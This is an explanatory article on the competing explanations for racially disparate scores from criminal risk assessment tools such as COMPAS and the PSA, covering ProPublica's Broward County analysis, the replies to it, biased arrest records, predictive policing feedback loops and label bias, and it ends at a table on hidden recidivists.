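# Why criminal risk assessment algorithms produce racially disparate outcomes: the competing explanations

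## How risk assessment tools work, and the disparity found in Broward County

A risk assessment tool is a checklist or statistical model that scores how likely a person is to face a new arrest or conviction, or to miss a court date. Courts, jails, prisons and probation services in the United States use these scores when they decide whom to release, on what conditions, and how closely to supervise them. Black defendants tend to receive higher scores than white defendants, and researchers have disagreed for a decade about why. Some blame the police records that go into the tools. Others point to the outcome that the tools predict, the age or origin of the model, differences in reoffending, the choice of fairness measure, or how judges use the scores. Much of the argument goes back to the use of one tool, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida.

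*Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026), a review of 56 studies, traces risk assessment tools back to semi-structured interviews in which assessors used their own judgement to decide the rating. Standard scoring sheets came next, at first with items on criminal history and later with items on treatment needs. Since the late 1990s, some developers have used machine learning, in which a computer program works out from past cases how much each item should count, a decision analysts used to make. The methods are mostly simple ones that statisticians have used for decades. According to the review, criminal risk assessment does not use deep neural networks or large language models.

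Agencies now use the tools at almost every decision point. Research from the early 2000s estimated that between 75% and 97% of probation, parole and community corrections agencies used such a tool. Judges may consult a score when setting bail. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that scores helped to set bond amounts in Fort Lauderdale, and listed nine states, including Wisconsin and Virginia, where judges received scores at sentencing. Parole boards consult scores when deciding on release, and probation officers consult them when setting the level of supervision.

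### From a questionnaire to a score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes the tool as part of a larger software suite with modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. In Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, pretrial staff complete a questionnaire of more than 130 questions with the defendant, usually on the day of jailing or the day after, and take some of the answers from official records. Race is not an input, but several inputs, such as employment and schooling, correlate with it.

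The software turns the answers into several scores, including one for any new offence and one for violence. Northpointe has published the form of the violence scale, which is a weighted sum:

violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance

Northpointe set each weight, w, according to how strongly the item correlated with later offences against persons in the company's own study data. Because both ages carry a minus sign, a young defendant with an early first arrest starts with a high score before any other item is counted. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method note to *Machine Bias*, found that defendants under 25 were 6.4 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a raised violence score, after controlling for criminal history, gender,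 race and later violence.

A raw sum means little by itself, so the software compares it with the sums of a reference population, called the norm group, and reports a position from 1 to 10. A score of 8 places the person in the eighth tenth of the norm group, counting from the bottom. It does not mean an 80% probability. The agency chooses the norm group when it installs the system. Northpointe's *FAQ Document* (2012) lists community corrections, jail populations, prison inmates and a composite as the options, and the same answers can produce a different score under each.

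If the people an agency scores resemble the norm group, about a tenth of them should receive each score from 1 to 10. The DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, found this pattern among 16,303 probation cases from 2009, and also found that re-arrest rose with each step up the scale. In Broward, by contrast, 1,440 of 7,214 pretrial defendants scored 1 and only 383 scored 10, according to *Predicting Crime*, an Elements of Data Science course chapter that reruns ProPublica's analysis. The norm group presumably scored higher overall than the people Broward was booking into jail.

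COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Sorting people into two groups also requires a cut-off above which a person counts as high risk. ProPublica chose 4, which the tool does not require, so medium and high scores both counted as high risk. ProPublica justified this choice by citing Northpointe's guidance, which described supervision agencies as more interested in those two bands.

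Developers also need a label, the recorded outcome that they train the model to predict and test it against. Northpointe describes its general recidivism score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. No agency sees offences directly, so in practice developers use a new arrest or charge as an imperfect proxy.

### One table of counts

ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to county criminal records up to 1 April 2016. A check of 400 random cases found matching errors in 3.75%. ProPublica counted a new charge within two years as re-arrest, but excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court. It then tried to remove everyone for whom it lacked two years of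 follow-up, apparently without complete success, which left 7,214 people. These are its counts for Black and white defendants, which the course chapter reproduces exactly from the public file.

| | Rated low (1–4) | Rated high (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no re-arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, re-arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no re-arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, re-arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

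All the measures in the dispute are fractions of this table, and they differ mainly in the denominator.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. It is 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a high rating. Among Black defendants, 805 of the 1,795 with no new arrest had a high rating, or 44.8%. Among white defendants, the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. This gap of nearly two to one was the core of ProPublica's case.

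The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had been rated low risk. It was higher for white defendants (461 / 966 = 48%) than for Black defendants (532 / 1,901 = 28%), the reverse of the gap in false positive rates. *Machine Bias* gives an example of each error. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and scored 8. Two years later she had no new charges. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions, had shoplifted tools and scored 3. He later committed a grand theft and was sentenced to eight years in prison. These two cases illustrate the errors but can't establish a pattern, so the evidence for the disparity is the data in the table.

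Positive predictive value is the share of defendants with a high rating who had a new arrest. It was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

Calibration applies the same idea to each score separately. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate whatever their group, so a 7 means the same for a Black defendant as for a white one. The table above cannot fully show whether the scores are calibrated, because it combines six scores into one category and four into the other.

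ProPublica also checked whether prior record could explain the difference in scores. It ran a regression that controlled for prior offences, age, gender, the seriousness of the charge and later re-arrest, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores

Northpointe answered the same year in *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, a paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. The paper compares defendants who received the same rating, because the rating is all that a judge has at the time of the decision. On ProPublica's own counts, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants with a high rating had no new arrest, so a high rating was, if anything, slightly more often wrong for white defendants. Among those with a low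 rating, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, the share of all ratings that proved correct. Calculated from the table, this was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers who were not speaking for the company, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They used a smaller ProPublica file of 5,278 Black and white defendants to test for bias by the standards psychologists apply to educational tests. Under those standards, a test is biased if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups, and a difference in average scores is not itself bias.

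Re-arrest rates within each COMPAS band came out fairly close:

| COMPAS band | White defendants with a re-arrest | Black defendants with a re-arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They also computed the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC for COMPAS was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, a difference that chance could easily explain. ProPublica's own ranking measure, which accounted for time to re-arrest, was lower but also nearly equal for the two groups, at 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Adding race to a regression that already included the score, age and gender did not significantly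 improve the prediction of re-arrest.

The evidence for violent offences is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the high band, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants had a new arrest for violence, and the other two bands had smaller gaps in the same direction. Flores and colleagues report that race was not statistically significant here either after they controlled for the score. But there were few violent re-arrests, and a test on few events can easily miss a real difference. If the scale is miscalibrated, it understates Black defendants' risk of re-arrest for violence relative to that of white defendants in the same band, which is the opposite of what a reader of *Machine Bias* would expect.

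They object that ProPublica tested Northpointe's recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed them for people already under supervision after a conviction. That is true, but Broward County itself gives the scales to people awaiting trial, so ProPublica tested the tool as the county used it, and the objection applies to the county's practice. Their objection about statistical significance is stronger. In a sample of more than 10,000 people, ProPublica treated a result with a p-value of 0.0578, above the usual 0.05 threshold, as a sign that the score worked differently by race.

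Their objection to the cut-off matters most for the table. They argue that COMPAS has three bands and that merging them into two creates errors the tool never made, because a medium score is not a prediction that someone will reoffend. They recommend repeating the analysis with only the high band counted as high risk. This lowers the false positive rate for both groups, to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but widens the relative gap from about two to one to nearly three to one. ProPublica's team (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) had already tried the stricter cut-off on their larger dataset and found rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

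ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica looked at how the tool had rated people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe looked at how often people with a given rating did not reoffend. Mathematicians have since proved that no imperfect score can equalise both measures when base rates differ, as they did in Broward County (51% and 39%).

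### An error in the data, and what survives it

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in the public data file that researchers on every side had used for three years without noticing it. Barenstein found it by plotting the dates on which defendants had taken the COMPAS questionnaire. The criminal records stopped on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up, and the two-year file should have excluded them. It contained 998 such people, all of whom had a new arrest. ProPublica had kept anyone who had been free and under observation for two years, or who had a new arrest within two years. People assessed after 1 April 2014 therefore stayed in the file only if the police had arrested them again.

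Removing the 998 lowers the two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the disputed measures is uneven.

| Measure | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's central finding holds after the correction. The false positive rate cannot change, because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because 62% of the 998 re-arrested defendants removed had a medium or high score, close to the 63% among the other re-arrested defendants.

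The correction has a larger effect on how useful the tool appears. On the corrected data, nearly half of all defendants with a high rating, and slightly more than half of the white defendants with one, had no new arrest within two years. The replies by Northpointe and by Flores and colleagues both used ProPublica's file, so the re-arrest rates they gave for each band are too high. Their main point, that a high rating goes with broadly similar re-arrest rates in both groups, still holds, but the rates are less similar than they reported. The difference in positive predictive value grows from about four percentage points to about six, and Black defendants with a high rating are still more likely than white defendants with one to have a new arrest.

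ProPublica assembled the Broward file to evaluate COMPAS after the tool was finished, though readers of the fairness literature sometimes mistake the file for the data used to build it. The data and model behind the recidivism scores are proprietary, and Barenstein thinks it unlikely that Northpointe made a mistake similar to the one in the Broward file when building them. The origin of the COMPAS pretrial release scale, which predicts failure to appear and new felonies, is known. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) gives its development sample as 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. A flaw in the Broward file is therefore not evidence of how Northpointe trained COMPAS, and training a model on Broward records would not reproduce COMPAS.

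Researchers have also relied on the Broward data more than one county's records justify. In the review by Atkinson and Casagrande, 79% of the studies concluded that machine learning can or does contribute to biased risk assessment, but the reviewers warn that this result depends heavily on a few real-world observations, above all the Broward data.

### From offence to court decision

A disparity like the one in ProPublica's table can arise at any of several stages, from policing to court. The competing explanations differ on which stage is at fault.

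| Stage | What happens | The explanation that finds the fault here |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | People do or do not commit a new offence | Groups reoffend at different rates because of their circumstances, and the tool records the difference |
| Arrest and record | Police detect some offences, make arrests and create a criminal history | Police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, so the records are biased |
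| Choice of label | Developers pick an outcome for the model to predict | Re-arrest is a poor stand-in for reoffending |
| Building and installing the model | Developers set the weights on one population, and an agency adopts the tool for another | The model is out of date, borrowed from elsewhere or faulty as software |
| Score and cut-off | The software ranks people, and an agency draws a line | One line across groups with different base rates yields different error rates |
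| Evaluation | Analysts compare ratings with outcomes | The fairness measures conflict, so some disparity will appear whatever the tool does |
| Decision | A judge or officer follows the recommendation or departs from it | People use the scores unevenly, or for purposes that the tool does not suit |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they do not all have the same remedy. Better police data might improve the label, but it would not stop a judge from departing from the recommendation more often for some defendants than for others. Correcting that might require retraining the judge.

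The Broward table is poor evidence for choosing among the competing explanations, largely because it relies on arrests twice. Past arrests go into the score, and new arrests determine whether the score was right. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another where people behave the same way, its residents will build up longer records, score higher, and then have more new arrests, so the tool will look well calibrated. The table would look the same if those residents really did offend more. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence from outside the court file about who offends and whom the police arrest for it.

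## Unequal policing in the criminal records that tools learn from

Surveys supply some of that outside evidence. Every year the US government asks a large sample of residents whether they have used illegal drugs or driven while drunk. A separate survey asks people about thefts and assaults against them, and whether an arrest followed. Comparing the answers with arrests can reveal differential enforcement, where the same offence is more likely to lead to arrest for one group than for another. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates from these surveys that Black and Hispanic men are more likely than white men to be arrested for the drug and drink-driving offences they commit. Police deployment is one reason. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites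 research from Seattle, where concentrating officers in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

If arrests are uneven in this way, the records are at least partly at fault, both as inputs to the score and as the sample of cases developers use to build a model. The same flaw affects re-arrest as the outcome to predict, which also raises separate problems.

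### From a patrol to a score

Police learn of some offences because a victim or witness reports them. They discover others, such as drug possession and drink-driving, mainly when an officer is there to notice, so the number recorded depends on where officers patrol and whom they stop. The officer may then make an arrest, issue a fine or give an informal warning, and a warning usually leaves no record for a risk assessment tool to count.

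The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool with a published formula. Its scale for the risk of a new arrest adds 1 point for a prior misdemeanour conviction, 1 for a prior felony conviction, 2 for a prior sentence to jail or prison and 3 for a charge already pending when the person was arrested. Violent convictions, missed court dates and being 22 or younger also add points. The total, at most 13, converts to a score from 1 to 6.

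Two 30-year-old men who both use drugs and are both arrested for shoplifting can get different PSA scores because police have searched one more often. Officers rarely patrol the first man's street, and he has no record, so he gets 0 points and the lowest score, 1. Officers often stop and search the second man. He has a misdemeanour conviction for possession (1 point) that brought a short jail sentence (2 points), and another possession charge is pending (3 points). His 6 points give him a score of 4. The PSA counts mostly convictions, so prosecutors and judges also contributed to the difference, but without the searches there would have been no possession charges to prosecute.

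Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, expressed this mechanism as a formula for any tool that adds up weighted inputs:

racial gap in scores = sum over all inputs of (racial gap in the input × weight of the input)

Both gaps compare Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would miss court or be arrested again if released. In New York City bail cases, every input the team examined differed by race in this comparison, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential.

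*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), an earlier study by the same team, analyzed 595,186 New York cases. The team's model would have recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, and still 7.9 points more often among people with the same misconduct potential.

These gaps are consistent with biased records but do not prove bias. The team estimated that 44% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released. When one group has a higher rate, its members who go on to do nothing wrong will usually still have longer records than their counterparts in the other group, so some gap would remain even if policing were perfectly even. The comparison also relies partly on new arrests, which the police again control. To isolate the effect of enforcement, researchers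 must estimate the offences that the police never recorded.

### Matching people on offending instead of arrests

Zilka and colleagues made such an estimate by calculating four scores with public formulas: the PSA's scales for new arrests and for new violent arrests, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, and OGRS3, a British scale for predicting reconviction. They first matched Black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The Black people scored higher by only 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range.

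That comparison assumes that people with equal arrest records have offended equally. To avoid this assumption, the team added simulated offences to the real arrests in four steps.

1. They took people with an arrest record from the court files of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, for 1992 to 2012. The analysis used a random sample of 10,000.
2. They estimated arrest rates, the share of offences that lead to arrest, for each type of offence and each group by age, sex and race. For drugs and drink-driving they used people's own survey answers. For theft, assault, robbery and sex offences they used victims' reports.
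3. They divided arrests by the arrest rate to get total offences. If a group has 100 arrests and 5% of its offences lead to arrest, it committed about 2,000 offences. At a rate of 10%, the same 100 arrests imply only 1,000. Subtracting the arrests from the part of the total that belongs to people with a record leaves the unrecorded offences.
4. They distributed the unrecorded offences at random among the people in each group, giving more to those who already had arrests for that type of offence.

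They then matched people again, this time on the total of real and simulated offences.

| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Virginia instrument | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

(Zilka and colleagues give the largest gap as 11.0 in their abstract and 10.7 in their detailed results.)

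The points are percentages of each scale's range, not differences in the probability of reoffending. On the PSA's six-step scale for new arrests, 7.1 points is about a third of a step. A gap of that size would appear if a third of Black defendants scored one step higher than white defendants with the same estimated offending, and the rest scored the same. This would change nothing for most people, but it could decide the recommendation for someone near a cut-off. On the same scale, the increase over the arrest-matched gap was largest for young men, at 8.3 points, compared with 1.7 for young women.

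The survey data largely determine the direction of the result. They imply that a Black person's arrest represents fewer offences than a white person's, so matching on offences has to pair Black people with white people who have fewer arrests. The study adds an estimate of the result's size, which depends on assumptions that the team could only partly check.

The analysis is reliable only if national arrest rates apply in Harris County, although enforcement varies a great deal from place to place. It also depends on survey respondents answering honestly, and the surveys miss people in prison and many of the poorest people. The records used for the Virginia instrument, which had the largest gap, lacked three of the factors in its score, including employment and length of residence.

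Two further assumptions concern who committed the unrecorded offences. The first, used for the figures in the table, is that people who already have an arrest record committed every estimated offence. Some offenders have never been arrested, and if the police are less likely to catch white offenders, more of these people will be white. When Zilka and colleagues instead used data to estimate the share of offences committed by people with an arrest record, the gaps generally shrank slightly. The second assumption is how closely unrecorded offending follows past arrests. No public data exist on this, so they tried several values. The Black–white gap persisted throughout. The results for Hispanic people varied much more, and the team considers them unreliable because the victim survey had too few Hispanic cases.

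Random allocation makes matching less precise, and imprecise matching can bring back part of the raw difference between groups. The team could have measured how much of the gap comes from this by doing a run with equal arrest rates for everyone, but they only ran the opposite test, raising Black arrest rates. A fivefold increase doubled the gap on the PSA's scale for new arrests. The study therefore gives good reason to think that matching on arrests hides a disparity, but it only roughly estimates the size of that disparity.

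### Records that send the police back

Unequal records can also lead to more unequal records if police use them to decide where to patrol. Predictive policing software guides patrols this way, by forecasting crime from past incidents. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the idea by applying the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of such software, to drug crime in Oakland, California.

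To estimate drug use without police data, they first built a synthetic population of Oakland that matched the city's demographics, then used the national drug survey to estimate how many users lived in each grid square. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

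Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to places already over-represented in the police data. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second run, they assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went, and added those crimes to the data. The forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

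PredPol answered that it does not forecast drug crime. It told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. PredPol thus accepted the point about drug records but limited where it applies. Another objection is that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. The feedback result does not depend on that map, because it follows from the assumption that more patrols find more crime.

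According to the news organisation The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders studied the use of their software in Los Angeles and found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where police patrolled. The software may therefore repeat an existing pattern without making it worse.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to explain why the pattern does not correct itself. The model represents the police database as an urn of coloured balls, with a red ball for each incident recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the force draws a ball, sends its one officer to the district it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

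Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but past patrols have left 60 incidents on file for A and 40 for B. The officer has a 60% chance of going to A, and is as likely to find crime there as in B. About 60% of newly recorded incidents therefore come from A, and the file stays near 60 to 40. The new data appear to confirm the old forecast, although A has no more crime than B.

Chance finds early on can move the ratio. In the long run, A's share of patrols follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 incidents, A's share averages 60% and ends between 50% and 70% in about 95% of runs. With only 6 and 4, the average is still 60%, but B ends up with most of the patrols in about one run in four. Nothing moves the share towards the correct value of 50%, whereas choosing districts at random with equal probability would soon show that they were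 equal.

Unequal crime rates make the result more extreme. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's figures for Oakland's two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier district, but the model sent 100% there. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

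Both studies concern where police patrol, not how individuals are scored. But patrols lead to arrests that later count against defendants in risk assessments. Neither study measured how much of the racial gap in risk scores comes from these feedback loops.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A model also needs past cases with known outcomes, and court decisions determine which outcomes are known. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed an offence if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which labels exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected.

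The missing cases are not a random sample. A judge may release a defendant with a poor record because an employer vouched for them in court, which the file may not mention. A model built on data from released defendants would then predict that people with poor records do fairly well, even though those the judge detained might have done worse.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for testing a model despite the gap. The analyst starts with defendants whom the most lenient judges released, uses the model to select some of them for detention until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the results. This works only because judges differ in leniency. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections often fail because, if every judge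 detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no released cases of that kind to reweight.

In New York, leaving out detained defendants would have changed the measured racial disparity only slightly. Judges there released 73% of defendants, and Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the results of judges with high release rates to estimate what the disparity would have been if everyone had been released. Their estimate was 7.9 points, and relying only on released defendants would have lowered it by 1.2 points. In a court that detains more people, researchers would have to estimate more of the outcomes.

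### When biased decisions favour the group they target

Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that prejudiced officials can produce the opposite of a prejudiced model. Their main example is a model trained on the results of past police searches to predict whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband.

For example, suppose that 10% of pedestrians in each racial group behave suspiciously, and that 40% of those pedestrians and 5% of the rest are carrying contraband. Overall, 8.5% of each group is carrying contraband. Officers notice suspicious behaviour but do not record it. They search white pedestrians only if they look suspicious, but search every Black pedestrian. If a developer then builds a model from the data, the result depends on what the model predicts.

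| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom police searched | 40% | 8.5% |
| Whether police will search the person | 10% | 100% |
| Contraband found, counting everyone not searched as clean | 4% | 8.5% |

In the top row, officers' prejudice makes Black pedestrians look safer than white pedestrians, although the groups are identical. This happens because officers search mainly those white pedestrians who are likely to be carrying something, but search every Black pedestrian. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and prove that the model's predictions for Black pedestrians fall as officers become more biased. In the other two rows, the model inherits the officers' bias.

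Reversal requires that outcomes be visible only for people whom officials selected, that officials apply a different threshold to one group, and that they act on information missing from the data. Rambachan and Roth checked the result with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They took stops that had led to a search and deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with more or less bias against Black pedestrians. As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black people fell in the riskier half of predictions when the model used only searched people, but more did under the two alternatives.

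The argument also applies to bail. A judge who is harsher to Black defendants releases only the Black defendants who seem especially safe. They do well after release, so a model built on released defendants will underestimate the risk of Black defendants in general. A judge's prejudice at bail could therefore make the tool more lenient towards Black defendants.

Criminal history works differently and resembles the bottom row of the table. An offence enters the record only if the police look for it and find it, and anyone they never searched counts as having a clean past. More searches therefore mean longer records and higher scores. Rambachan and Roth's proofs concern the outcome a model predicts and assume officials record it accurately, so they do not apply to Zilka and colleagues' mechanism. The proofs also guarantee a reversal only if the model uses race or other inputs that predict it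 well. Most risk assessment tools exclude race, and when the remaining inputs predict it only partly, the effect can go in either direction.

A court's data can include both criminal records lengthened by heavy policing and a group of released defendants who are unusually safe because judges were harsh. The net effect on scores depends on the place, and knowing that officials were biased is not enough to determine it.

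### Repairing the records

The most direct remedy is to give less weight to arrests that depend heavily on police discretion. Zilka and colleagues recommend discounting arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest varies most between groups. They did not build and test such a tool, but their results suggest this could help. The PSA's scale for violent arrests had a smaller gap than its scale for all arrests (4.7 against 7.1 points), and they think drug and drink-driving records probably explain the difference. The violence scale still adds a point for any prior conviction, so the comparison does not show how small the gap would be without those records.

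Dropping an input can even improve accuracy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider two people with the same number of arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, but a model trained on arrests will raise their score because the police are more likely to arrest them again. Leaving out the neighbourhood avoids this error. The team tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, using simulated reoffending because actual reoffending can't be fully observed. The model without neighbourhood predicted offending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, and worse when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Developers deciding whether to drop an input usually have to assume how these offending rates compare.

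Ensign and colleagues propose a form of reweighting for patrol data. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district and 10% in another, the force would discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second before updating the forecast. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm close to the correct split between districts. The method assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the team warns that it may fail otherwise. It also corrects forecasts for places and would not change individuals' existing records.

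Arnold and colleagues adjust the inputs before building the model. For each input, they estimate the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential and subtract it. In the New York data, this removed the 2.5-point gap in scores. Prediction error also fell by 12.1% compared with the conventional model, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. However, the method uses race explicitly, which may expose an agency to a claim of unlawful differential treatment. It also measures misconduct partly by re-arrest, so any police bias in that outcome stays in the model.

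All these tests used simulations or past case files, so they do not show how detention rates would change if a court adopted the repair. Better data would help with each test. Zilka and colleagues call for local estimates of arrest rates by group and neighbourhood, and for long-term studies that follow the same people's offending and arrests. With local estimates, a county could work out which arrests to discount and by how much, instead of relying on national averages as the Harris County study had to.

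## Predicting arrest when the aim is to predict offending

Even with accurate criminal records, a county must still decide what its tool should predict. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another offence, but developers usually train and test their tools on re-arrest. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024), most research on algorithmic bias treats arrest as if it were an unbiased measure of offending. Even researchers who doubt this measure tend to use it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses re-arrest to test whether COMPAS does more than flag young defendants, but states that it does not recommend building models on that outcome.

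If the label is at fault, better inputs will not help. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, a person has a new arrest only if they reoffend and the police catch them:

chance of re-arrest = chance of reoffending × chance that reoffending leads to arrest

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people reoffend at the same rate, but one group lives in a more heavily policed area. For simplicity, nobody reoffends more than once.

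| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Chance that the offence leads to arrest | 50% | 30% |
| Have a new arrest | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) |

Suppose the developers have perfect inputs, with a correct address for everyone and a full list of past offences, including those the police missed. The offence lists look the same in both groups, but the addresses differ, and a model trained on re-arrest will associate A's area with more new arrests. It will score group A at 20% and group B at 12%, making A look two-thirds riskier although the two groups behave identically.

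This score passes any calibration test that uses arrest data, because 20% of the people scored at 20% are arrested again, as are 12% of those scored at 12%. If an agency set a cut-off between the two scores, the groups' false positive rates would differ. But a defender of the tool could attribute that gap to the groups' different base rates of arrest, which in this example differ only because of enforcement.

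The harm falls on people near the cut-off. If half of each group has a 60% chance of reoffending and the other half a 20% chance, the riskier half of group A will score 30% and the riskier half of group B 18%. A cut-off at 20% then marks group A's riskier half as high risk but misses group B's, who are just as likely to reoffend.

A tool that predicted offending correctly would look biased on the same data. It would treat the two groups alike, but members of group A would have more new arrests than members of group B with the same score. An analyst would naturally conclude that the tool understates group A's risk and want to raise that group's scores.

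Measured accuracy has the same weakness. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if the measure of error is biased, a rise in measured errors is a poor guide to how much a fairness rule worsens predictions of offending. They are right, but they also note that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, and without such data it is also hard to show that the fairer model predicts offending better.

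### How much label bias would overturn the COMPAS findings

Since nobody can observe the true label, one option is to ask how wrong the recorded label would have to be before a published conclusion failed. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this with a model of "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without a new arrest. The parameter α is their share of a group:

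α = true reoffending rate − recorded re-arrest rate

The model assumes that police never arrest an innocent person and that they catch every Black reoffender, so all the hidden recidivists are white. Neither assumption is realistic, but the second is mainly a simplification, because α can also be read as the extra share of hidden recidivists among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

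In Broward County, an α of 0.12 would account for the whole gap in recorded re-arrest rates. The two groups would actually have reoffended at the same rate, and about 295 of the 2,454 white defendants would be hidden recidivists. Whether ProPublica's disparities would then disappear depends on how COMPAS had rated those 295 people. Applying the model to ProPublica's counts gives the following results for two plausible cases.

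| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White, if COMPAS rated the hidden recidivists like people with a new arrest | White, if it rated them like people without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 16% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 48% | 54% |
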